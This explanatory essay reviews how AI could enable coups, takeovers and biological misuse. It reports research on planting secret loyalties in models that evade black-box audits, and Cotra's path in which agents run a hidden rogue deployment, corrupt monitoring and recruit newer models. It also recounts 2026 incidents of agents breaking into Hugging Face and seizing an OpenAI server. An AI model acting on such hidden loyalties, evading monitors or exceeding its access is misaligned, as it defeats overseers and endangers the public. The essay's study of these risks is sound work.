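Spreading control of AI systems among several officers would restore something like the old need for supporters, because a plotter would again have to persuade several people. It would protect a country only if the officers were independent of the leader, and a leader who had spent years appointing loyalists could probably get around it.

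### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, put into an AI system on purpose, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is most likely to plant one, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power could also try.

In their account, the head of the company first replaces much of the research staff with AI systems that answer to him. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the government and the army buy the company's models, or weapons those models designed. The systems pass their tests and work normally until he tells them to act.

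The plan requires AI that can do nearly all of the research by itself. In April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published, planting a loyalty in a major model took a lot of technical work, and coworkers would probably have noticed, for example when reviewing the code, checking the training data or comparing the finished model with a digital fingerprint taken straight after training. The army's own checks come very late, and by then the loyal systems may have helped to build the tests. Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could run the whole process, and that armies buy from several suppliers.

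In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, each on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the assistant encouraged the user to act, for example through violence or sabotage. In the rest, either the user lacked such views or the politician was a different one, and the assistant refused.

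The training worked fairly well. In new conversations, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when both conditions held. They showed it in at most 1 in 40 conversations when the user lacked the relevant views, and in at most 1 in 100 when the conversation involved a different politician. In ordinary use, they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, from asking about a loyalty to writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, these methods never found the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the politician, the best result was five successes in 30 attempts (17%). Petri, an automated tool that holds many test conversations with a model, could reliably tell the loyal models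 from normal ones only when given both the politician and the trigger.

An auditor could in principle test every combination of possible beneficiary and trigger. With 1,000 beneficiaries, 100 triggers and 20 test conversations per combination, that would take two million conversations, and the auditor would still have to guess the right trigger. Suspecting particular people narrows the search a great deal, because few people are in a position to tamper with a company's models.

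Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random samples from the training data and rate how worrying each was. When one sample in eight came from the loyalty training, five of the seven top-rated samples came from it. When the share fell to one in 32, one of the three top-rated samples did. These numbers are small, but a single bad sample is enough to start an investigation. However, the samples openly encouraged violence, and other research suggests that an attacker can write harmful training data that looks innocent. An outside auditor would also need access to the data, and in Davidson and colleagues' scenario the person behind the loyalty training controls that access.

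Planted loyalties may still be detectable. Lamerton and Roger did not examine the models' internal workings, and they cite earlier research that found hidden objectives this way after direct questioning had missed them. Their models were small, and the loyalty affected only conversations of a certain type. A simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply, took fewer than 1,000 training examples to install, while the loyalty needed the full 60,000. A loyalty that could guide an army through a coup would presumably need much more training data, so honest colleagues would have more to notice as long as people do the training.

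### Exclusive access to the best AI

The third mechanism depends more on who can use the AI than on whom it serves. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had similar AI, different groups could keep one another in check, and a coup would remain difficult. They worry that a few company executives or government officials might have much better AI than anyone else.

They expect access to narrow both between companies and within them. Training costs are rising, and a company that automates AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for security reasons. Inside a company, managers will keep most staff from using the most dangerous abilities, often for good reasons, but the head of the company may demand an exemption. If AI then replaces the researchers, only a handful of people may know what the newest model can do.

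Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how much labour this handful of people might command. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company would have the computing power of between one million and ten billion brains. The range is very wide, and converting computing power into labour this way assumes that AI will get as much out of each calculation as a brain does. But even the low end would be equivalent to a million workers who never sleep, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing.

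The plotters could use this workforce to hack any autonomous weapons the army had, or to build their own in secret. Both plans depend on these weapons defeating the rest of the army, which is far from certain. The plotters could also use the workforce to plan political strategy, write propaganda and find gaps in the constitution, none of which requires robots.

AI company employees are the most likely to notice preparations for a coup, since they can see which models exist and who is using the computers. Davidson and colleagues want companies to log all use of their strongest models and let auditors, legislators from several parties and many of their own staff see the records. They would release abilities such as political strategy to the public where possible. Wide release of hacking and weapons research abilities would help terrorists and hostile states, so they recommend sharing those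 with a few independent bodies. That seems right, although the model could be stolen from any of these bodies.

Company heads may have less opportunity than this mechanism suggests, because governments have police and armies. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, estimates how likely it is that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligent AI arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures are largely guesswork, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

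### Whether rulers can do without people

In a Foreign Affairs article from autumn 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubt that AI can free a ruler from depending on others. A dictator, they write, needs capable subordinates, but a capable general is also well placed to overthrow him, so dictators tend to choose loyal mediocrities and end up governing badly. AI seems to offer a way out of this old problem, because a dictator can use it to watch subordinates more closely or replace them.

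China's Zero Trust system monitored officials by comparing records from more than 150 government databases, and it flagged 8,700 people for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a ruler who replaces subordinates with AI still needs people to build, maintain and retrain it. The ruler can't judge this work himself, so he comes to depend on a small group of engineers and data scientists who decide what he sees. Gunitsky and Schneier compare this group to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and sometimes removed them. Russia has already made concessions to keep such people, offering cheaper mortgages and deferment from military service to IT specialists who stayed after others began leaving in 2022.

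Zero Trust is good evidence that officials will resist surveillance while they have leverage. These officials had leverage because local governments still needed them to do their jobs. They would not have this leverage in a state that had already replaced them with AI, but so far there is no such state to study.

Gunitsky and Schneier's argument therefore depends mostly on the engineers, whose role is changing quickly. If Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research keeps growing as it did in 2026, an automated state may need very few people to maintain its software. It would still need technicians for its data centres and power stations until robots could do that work too. The ruler would also need a way to know whether the AI maintaining the software was loyal to him. Secret loyalties would be as hard for him to detect as for anyone else, and the people who check the models might be the hardest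 for him to dismiss.

So the dependence on human supporters will probably last for some years, but the number of people needed will shrink. That is not very reassuring about coups, because ten engineers are much easier to bribe, threaten or recruit in secret than a thousand officers. The engineers might even stage the coup themselves. A plotter also only needs engineers not to interfere for a few days, whereas a regime has to keep them loyal for decades. But an engineer who delays a warning or shuts down a control system at the right moment could ruin a coup in an hour.

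Many autocracies would have to rent their AI from abroad, which gives foreigners a way to interfere. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will run a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans. A plotter who relied on a foreign company's model could suddenly lose access to it. After an American order in June 2026 barred foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until the end of the month. This would not protect the United States, because several of the leading companies are based there.

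Enforcement is a separate difficulty. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that AI helps autocrats see what people are doing, but they still need henchmen to act on that information, and henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a strong argument about present-day regimes, but how long it holds depends on how soon robots can make the arrests.

Surveillance also has limits. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a cycle in which Chinese authorities tighten control at politically sensitive moments, provoke a backlash by catching too many people, and then abruptly loosen control. A ruler using surveillance to find disloyal officers would have a similar problem. A sensitive system would lead the ruler to accuse loyal officers, perhaps giving them a reason to rebel, while a lenient one would miss real conspirators.

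AI can also help people resist power grabs. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) argues that AI gives activists new ways to organise and makes it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. This helps a good deal against democratic backsliding, which takes years, but would help much less against a coup that was over in days, especially if the plotters had better AI than everyone else.

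### Conditions in 2026

Several governments have announced plans to hand much of their administration to AI. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that autonomous agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. Neither plan is finished, and politicians often promise more automation than they deliver. The effect on a president's power also depends on which jobs are automated first. Automating driving licence renewals adds little, while automating the electoral roll or the choice of whom the police investigate adds much more.

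Democracies are automating government work too. According to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025), the Trump administration planned to use an AI tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* describes a line of thinking in which private-sector AI helps a president get rid of mid-level officials who obstruct him, and notes that the same technology would help Chinese leaders build machine officials that carry out the party's programme perfectly. Removing officials who obstruct a president also removes people who could refuse an unlawful order, even if the president isn't planning a coup and has a fair complaint that they are blocking lawful policies.

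Courts matter because they decide whether a seizure of power is lawful. China's "smart courts" give judges an automated analysis of each case with a recommended outcome, which leaves them less discretion, according to Asia Times (2026). Canada and Britain allow AI in court administration but not in formal decisions. Surveillance has spread in both democracies and autocracies. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six AI systems for mass surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information. One is a network of number-plate cameras built by Flock, a private American company.

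Armed forces are much further from meeting the conditions. When *AI-Enabled Coups* came out in April 2025, military AI followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping its use within the law. No country is publicly known to have built an autonomous force since then that could hold a capital city without soldiers. Smaller systems may be secret, but thousands of robots able to replace an army's infantry would be difficult to hide.

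The conditions for exclusive access already exist in a mild form inside AI companies. Companies use new models for months before releasing them, and some never reach the public. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's research model only because it attacked Hugging Face. Limiting Astra's full hacking abilities to a few testers is sensible protection against criminals, but this kind of restriction could also leave a few executives with abilities nobody else has. So far, though, many employees work with these models, and competing companies have models of roughly similar strength.

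Developers' written rules have improved. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that existing rules for AI behaviour had not been designed with coups in mind. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, so the company is deliberately trying to make the model a check on coups, as the people whose help coups required have been in the past.

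It is unclear how much such a rule would achieve. It applies to Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A plotter could split the work into tasks that look like ordinary lobbying or legal research. Senior staff might be able to use a version without safeguards or train a new one, but they would need either technical help or very capable AI to do so, and colleagues might ask why. Davidson and colleagues add that many people who seize power are opportunists, so removing an easy opportunity could prevent some attempts even if a determined plotter could get round the rule.

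No documented coup attempt has relied on AI in place of human supporters. Plotters may well have used chatbots to draft speeches or plans without anyone recording it, but they would still have needed soldiers. The absence of a case is weak evidence about the next few years, because there are not yet enough machines that could replace soldiers. A coup in which AI misleads officers, or helps a leader track and prosecute opponents, needs much less new technology and could plausibly come first.

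## Whether AI agents or an AI company could overpower a state

An AI takeover and a coup by the leaders of an AI company both require hard power, or the consent of the people who hold it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an early article on this risk, claims that advanced AI could win a fight against the combined forces of the entire world. "Defeat" here means killing people, enslaving them or holding them by force. More recent accounts try to explain how software on a company's computers could gain that much power.

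### From a rogue deployment to an army

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, described a possible path in a blog post at the end of August 2026. It starts inside an AI company and reaches armies only at the end:

1. Agents set up a rogue deployment inside the company that made them and keep it running in secret.
2. They draw newer and more capable models into the group, try to make those models serve its interests, and weaken the company's security and monitoring.
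3. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls its operations and the development of future AI.
4. Governments and armies, meanwhile, come to depend fully on such systems.
5. The group uses that dependence to seize hard power.

The agents would not have to build much themselves. The company would keep paying for computing power and training better models, and the rogue group would benefit from both.

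Cotra thinks the leading agents will likely be *capable* of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She dates only this capability and does not predict a takeover in that time. She is less sure that agents will want to try, but thinks another jump as large as the last one in how many agents cooperate, how ambitious their aims are and how much they deceive could be enough to motivate them. She claims only that it seems plausible for the later steps to follow, ending in a takeover.

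Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover by early 2027, probably because she also wrote that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. "Halfway" refers to how serious the behaviour was, not to the probability of a takeover, and the second half could be much harder than the first.

The July attack, in which agents took control of an OpenAI server and later regained control, makes the first step believable. But the agents hardly tried to hide from people, and a lasting deployment has to survive restarts, changed passwords and staff who are now looking for it. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated grader. That may be true, but how easily they could have done so is a guess.

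The second step needs newer models to adopt the group's aims. The July group included two different models, so recruitment across models can happen. But both had the same tasks and the same goal. A model that OpenAI trains next year for different work might have no reason to join, or might report the group.

### When a state depends on one company

In an essay on whether a company could overpower nations, Cotra makes a separate argument that does not require misaligned AI. She expects people to need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already have to use it to find and fix security flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to catch faster and subtler fraud, and police may need intelligent drones to prevent assassinations by drone. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run armies.

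She sees danger even if no company is far ahead. Developers will probably train the American and Chinese systems in broadly similar ways. If both turned out badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even with different goals. But her main concern in the essay is a single company that gets far ahead of the rest.

The leading companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. That gap matters little while progress is steady, but it would matter much more if AI sped up AI research. If a company were three months ahead when its research started to run ten times faster, it would make 3 × 10 = 30 months of progress at the old pace before its rival reached the same point and sped up too. That is roughly the progress from the chatbots of early 2024 to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If research ran only three times faster, the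 same lead would produce nine months of progress.

In calendar time, though, the rival is still only three months behind. This matters a lot for hard power, because building factories and testing weapons take calendar time. Suppose the leader designs a new weapon as soon as it can, then needs a year to build it in useful numbers. The rival's AI reaches the same level after three months, which leaves the government nine months to buy the rival's models and prepare a defence. A short lead is therefore most dangerous in areas where software is enough, such as hacking. The lead would grow beyond three months if the leader used its head start to sabotage the rival, or if the rival had too little computing power to advance at the same speed.

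Cotra describes two ways a company could use a large lead in AI. It could sell its AI to the government, whose army and police would then rely on systems that might obey the company's head over the president. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the army. She wants to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside body checking both. The first rule would narrow the exclusive access described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, and the second would help against secret loyalties if the outside body could detect them.

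Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a similar fear. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he describes one to three companies taking over most jobs while choosing their AI's values in private. Slightly biased chatbots could then swing elections without anyone detecting it. But he too thinks that hard power would come later, with robot armies commanded by superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability). He also complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. If that continues, a company could run almost entirely on AI while the army still relies on people.

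No state depended on one AI company in this way in 2026. Early that year the Trump administration fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the administration stopped working with Anthropic, switched to OpenAI and named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that could have cut it off from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic was soon back in talks with the military. The government could drop a leading supplier because OpenAI's models were about as good, but a company with a 30-month lead would have no comparable rival. Switching suppliers would also do little to protect against misalignment if the new supplier's models had the same faults, and agents from both companies broke into real organisations that year.

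### Three routes to hard power

Steckler (2026) answers Cotra directly in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. Jake Steckler is a research scholar at GovAI, an AI policy organisation, and a former US Army aviation officer. He takes the break-ins of 2026 seriously but doubts that they are the start of a military takeover. For a takeover to happen, AI systems would have to want hard power, be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and face people careless enough to let them. He grants the first condition for the sake of argument and considers three routes: AI could take over existing weapons, build its own, or get armed forces to stand down.

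Taking over existing weapons would be hard because most of them are offline and need people to work them. The United States has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Amodei wrote in September that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). That would be a disaster, but it wouldn't give AI control of an army.

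Even helicopters that nobody can hack need fuel, spare parts and orders. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) expects armed forces to adopt AI agents for logistics, maintenance and offensive hacking over the next few years. An AI system that ran those services could strand units or send them to the wrong place without controlling a single weapon. Soldiers would fall back on radios and paper, which is slow but workable, and armies can practise it. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. Units that can work without a network are harder for distant agents to reach. But drones that work without a network have to carry their own AI, and no operator could intervene if that AI acted on a hidden disposition it had acquired in training.

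A company is better placed than a group of rogue agents to build new weapons, because it can legally buy land, hire people and order parts. Designing a useful weapon does not take a large staff. SpektreWorks, an American firm with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Producing enough weapons is much harder. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, and American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. A private arsenal near that scale would need suppliers, warehouses and test sites that a government could hardly overlook.

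In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) makes the same point against *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent system kills humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels. Kaveh thinks such stories treat the physical world like a computer to hack, or a chessboard on which the cleverer player always wins. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that a coordinated attack would be hard to prepare without detection. But he is arguing against human extinction, which is a much stronger claim than a takeover. AI systems in control of a government could leave people alive and tell them to build the factories, and would have good reason to do so as long as AI needed human technicians.

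The third route is to get armed forces to stand down. AI could threaten, blackmail or persuade political leaders into ordering their troops not to resist. Or it could gain control of something so dangerous that nobody dared to fight back, such as the American nuclear arsenal. This route avoids most of the physical obstacles, since the army's equipment can stay where it is. I think the evidence on procurement is less informative about this route than about the other two.

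Nuclear weapons have some protection of their own because the United States and China have agreed that AI should never decide whether to use them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes this agreement as only a starting point and discusses AI's gradual entry into command and early-warning systems. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* finds that AI is moving into "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's nuclear launch and disable the missiles beforehand. A person would still authorise any launch, but might do so because of a false warning. Deceiving a president into a nuclear war would still fall far short of controlling the country afterwards.

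### How quickly armies adopt AI

Steckler has the most evidence on Cotra's fourth step, in which armies come to depend on AI. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives a fuller account, using autonomous drones as its example. It covers eight kinds of barrier: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

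The Replicator programme ran into several of them at once. In 2023 the Biden administration promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds of drones, most of them a model that costs about $100,000 apiece and had struggled in Ukraine. Steckler blames committees that bought what they knew, offices with overlapping responsibilities and a weak industrial base. He also describes how his own unit paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which could not launch quickly enough or fly in the same weather as the helicopters. Some units went to war without their drones, but the Army kept the pairing programme going until 2025.

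Even in Ukraine, where the need for automation is great, drones still have human pilots. AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, yet Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was recruiting more.

Steckler wrote both pieces, so the Carnegie study adds detail to his October argument but does not independently confirm it. Others broadly agree with him about the pace. Ruzic (2026) compares several countries' procurement in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* and concludes that the American problem is institutional, not technological. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that competition may eventually push people out of military decisions because they are too slow, though he expected this to take decades.

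Software has spread much faster than drones. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform where staff can use AI models, 54 days after the order to build it. Within about six months it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, and they had created 100,000 custom agents, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Many of those users may only be summarising documents, so the figure is better evidence of how fast AI can reach an army than of how much the army depends on it.

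The Pentagon comes closer to depending on AI in Maven, its system for finding targets. An official quoted in the Carnegie study says Maven could handle fewer than 100 targets a day before AI image recognition, 1,000 with it, and 5,000, or one every 17 seconds, once Claude was added. People still approve the strikes, but at that rate they can't examine each target with much care, so an AI system would have many chances to mislead them. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, notes that the Pentagon has spent 18 months removing many of its own rules against AI adoption, but expects AI use to stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless the department builds up its policy, workforce and infrastructure.

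A major war would speed things up by removing some obstacles, but not all of them. Steckler expects political resistance to fade first, followed by much of the bureaucracy, with military culture changing once soldiers see the losses old methods cause. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The shortage of non-Chinese parts and the hardest technical problems would remain. He thinks commanders would keep their authority over the use of force in the near term, but says a much larger and faster war might change that.

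These figures all describe very large armed forces, most of them American. A small country with a few thousand soldiers could come to depend on a foreign company's AI much sooner. Overpowering such a country would be terrible for its people, but would not bring control over the states that host the leading AI companies.

### Multiplying the steps

Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he concludes that the worst scenarios are improbable by default because they require so many unlikely things to happen together. *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, an earlier critique on Gary Marcus's newsletter, similarly argues that each stage of the story is less likely than the one before. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* objects that real events involve more people and messier plots than takeover stories do, so somebody has more chances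 to interrupt a takeover.

Steckler gives no probabilities. If Cotra's five steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Two people who both call every step uncertain can therefore differ more than tenfold about the outcome, so most of the argument is about how likely each step is. The number of steps is a poor guide to the overall chance, because anyone can divide one step into two. If a step with a 50% chance is split into two with about a 71% chance each, the overall chance stays the same. Giving each half 50% would wrongly lower it.

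Having more than one way to seize force raises the overall chance of takeover. Suppose the first four steps have an 80% chance each, and the last, seizing force, has a 20% chance by any one route. With one route, the chance of takeover is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which raises the chance of takeover to about 20%. But the routes may not be independent. If alert and well-organised governments would defeat all three for the same reasons, the second and third routes add almost nothing, and the chance falls back towards 8%.

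Links between the steps can matter even more. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, with very capable AI that people trust too much, or careful. Each step has a 90% chance in the careless world and a 10% chance in the careful one. Averaged over both, each step still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2, or about 30%, which is about ten times the figure for independent steps. Cotra's steps seem linked in this way. A company that misses a rogue deployment is more likely to miss corrupted successors too, and agents that control a company's AI development could help design the systems it sells to armies.

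The links between the company and the army are weaker. Carelessness at OpenAI does not make the Pentagon buy drones faster, and the guards of the army's helicopters do not work for an AI company. Steckler's objection is strongest here, and it probably justifies a much lower estimate for the military steps over the next few years than for the steps inside a company.

The difficulty of the last step could also deter AI systems from trying the earlier ones. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments assume an AI powerful enough to take over very easily, by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh its chance of success against what it might lose by failing. A cautious system might never try, or might wait until armies had changed.

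### Delay and prevention

Many of the obstacles would only delay a takeover, so they would not stop a hidden group of agents that could wait. Manufacturers can replace Chinese parts, engineers can improve the chips in drones, and armies eventually replace outdated forces, as they did with cavalry. If AI research speeds up within a few years, as Kokotajlo expects, AI may itself solve some of the technical problems. The timing would then depend mostly on the slower work of retraining units and building factories.

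Waiting is also risky for such a group, because someone may find it. Suppose staff have a 5% chance each month of finding and removing a rogue deployment. It would then have a 54% chance of lasting one year, a 16% chance of lasting three and a 5% chance of lasting five. If automating an army takes five years longer, people would have a good chance of catching the agents first. This is perhaps the strongest argument for Steckler's optimism, and he expects the world to become more alert to AI risks in the meantime.

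However, the calculation depends heavily on the monthly figure. Agents that had corrupted the company's monitoring might reduce it to 1%, which would give them a 55% chance of lasting all five years. Kokotajlo warns in the 80,000 Hours interview that capable systems might hide their misalignment until they no longer need to. Finding the agents also would not stop them if staff then let the work continue, as OpenAI's staff did before the July attack.

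Preventing a takeover requires measures that still work once AI is good enough to run an army. Governments could keep a second supplier, whose models are trained separately, so that they can drop the first. They could leave nuclear launch decisions to people and give them sources of warning that do not all pass through the same AI. Thorough testing also helps, because it slows adoption and can reveal a model that misbehaves. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler wants testing capacity expanded, with teams that attack autonomous systems as an enemy would.

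Crewed and offline equipment prevents a takeover as long as an army keeps enough of it, along with soldiers who can use it without AI. A government could choose to give these up, and competition with a rival might push it to do so. Units that fight without AI cost money in peacetime and could lose to a fully automated enemy, so generals will find it hard to justify funding them.

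## Biological misuse and the barriers AI would have to lower

Biological misuse is the catastrophe that someone with no power could most plausibly cause, because starting an epidemic does not require an army or the cooperation of officials. But biological attacks have been very rare, and AI adds to the risk only if it weakens whatever has kept them rare.

### Why attacks have been rare

Most people don't want to kill large numbers of strangers, as David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

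People who want to cause mass death usually lack the skill, and the practical work often fails even for people who have it. An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials, produce a working weapon and release it, and a failure at any stage can end the attempt. To take an invented example, a novice might have a 90% chance of getting through planning, 50% for acquisition, 5% for production and 20% for release. The chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.45%. An AI system that made the planning perfect would increase this overall chance only to 0.5%, while one that raised the chance of successful production to 50% would increase it to 4.5%. The danger from AI assistance therefore depends heavily on which stage it helps with.

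Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released what it had produced several times in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, because the material was harmless or too weak and the cult was bad at spreading it. In 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. Sarin is a chemical and cannot spread from person to person, so the attack is weak evidence of whether the cult could have caused an epidemic.

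Even the sarin attack went badly by the cult's own standards. Manheim says that the members had not worked out where and how to release the sarin, and Transformer estimates that their original plan could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Advice on planning might have helped with the release, but it would not have made the cult's failed biological material work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, notes that most tests cover laboratory work and that researchers know less about how much AI helps with the operational side.

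### Amodei's argument

Amodei argues that AI could bring together ability and murderous intent, which have mostly belonged to different people. The argument has four premises:

1. Killing on a very large scale takes both motive and ability.
2. People able to make a biological weapon rarely have the motive.
3. AI could give the ability to people who have the motive but lack the skill.
4. Sooner or later, at least one of them would use it.

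The first premise is hard to dispute. In support of the second, Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, because someone with a doctorate in molecular biology is probably disciplined and has a promising career to lose. There are exceptions, such as the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters.

A rough example shows why the third premise would matter so much. Suppose that 200,000 of a country's 200 million adults have the necessary skills, and that one adult in a million wants to cause mass death. If skills and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.2. If AI gave everyone the skills, that number would rise to 200.

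Amodei says some key steps and much of the practical know-how cannot be found with a search engine, so the sceptics' old claim that chatbots only repeated what anyone could find that way was never true. Götting adds that getting an organised answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment, money and months of successful laboratory work as well as knowledge. RAND, an American research organisation, recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, visited the White House complex in 2023 with a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a pandemic agent. He said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. But the ingredients were unassembled, and Casagrande had expertise that a novice would lack, so the demonstration was much better evidence about access to information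 than about the ability to produce a weapon.

Amodei argues that AI can do more than provide a recipe. He compares its help to technical support for someone who is bad with computers, but lasting weeks or months. The user would describe what had gone wrong, try the suggested fix and report the result. If models can do this reliably, they could help novices with production, where most would otherwise fail.

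Amodei himself raises what he considers the best objection to the fourth premise. A disturbed person may not want to use a biological weapon even if it becomes easier to make. Such a weapon could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Making one would also take more patience than most of them have. If only one in a hundred of the 200 people in the example persisted, two would be left.

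He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change, and because ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, will put years of effort into an attack. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and across millions of users. This conclusion seems reasonable if the third premise is true. The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it depends on how a few unusual people would behave.

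### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced technician may see at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how they can tell. If dangerous laboratory work depends heavily on such skill, a novice with perfect written instructions could still fail for months.

Aum's biological failures are consistent with this view, but one failed programme isn't enough to show which explanation is correct. The cult's scientists may have lacked the right practical experience, or the cult may have chosen its materials badly or managed the work poorly.

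In a 2025 laboratory trial, novices worked with or without help from language models. SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore probably not the only thing holding the novices back. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, but users would still have to practise the laboratory work themselves.

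Tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier if the attacker can get another person or a machine to do the practical work. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) announces a programme at the non-profit Sentinel Bio that will start with providers of such services, including contract research companies and automated laboratories. These providers can check their customers and ask what the work is for, so they could become a barrier themselves.

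### What each kind of AI could change

The harm from a biological weapon depends above all on whether the disease spreads between people. Suppose an attack infects 100 people. If each infected person infects 0.5 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 200 cases. If each infects two others, the tenth round of infection alone produces about 100,000 cases. Smallpox, a natural disease that spreads between people, killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer.

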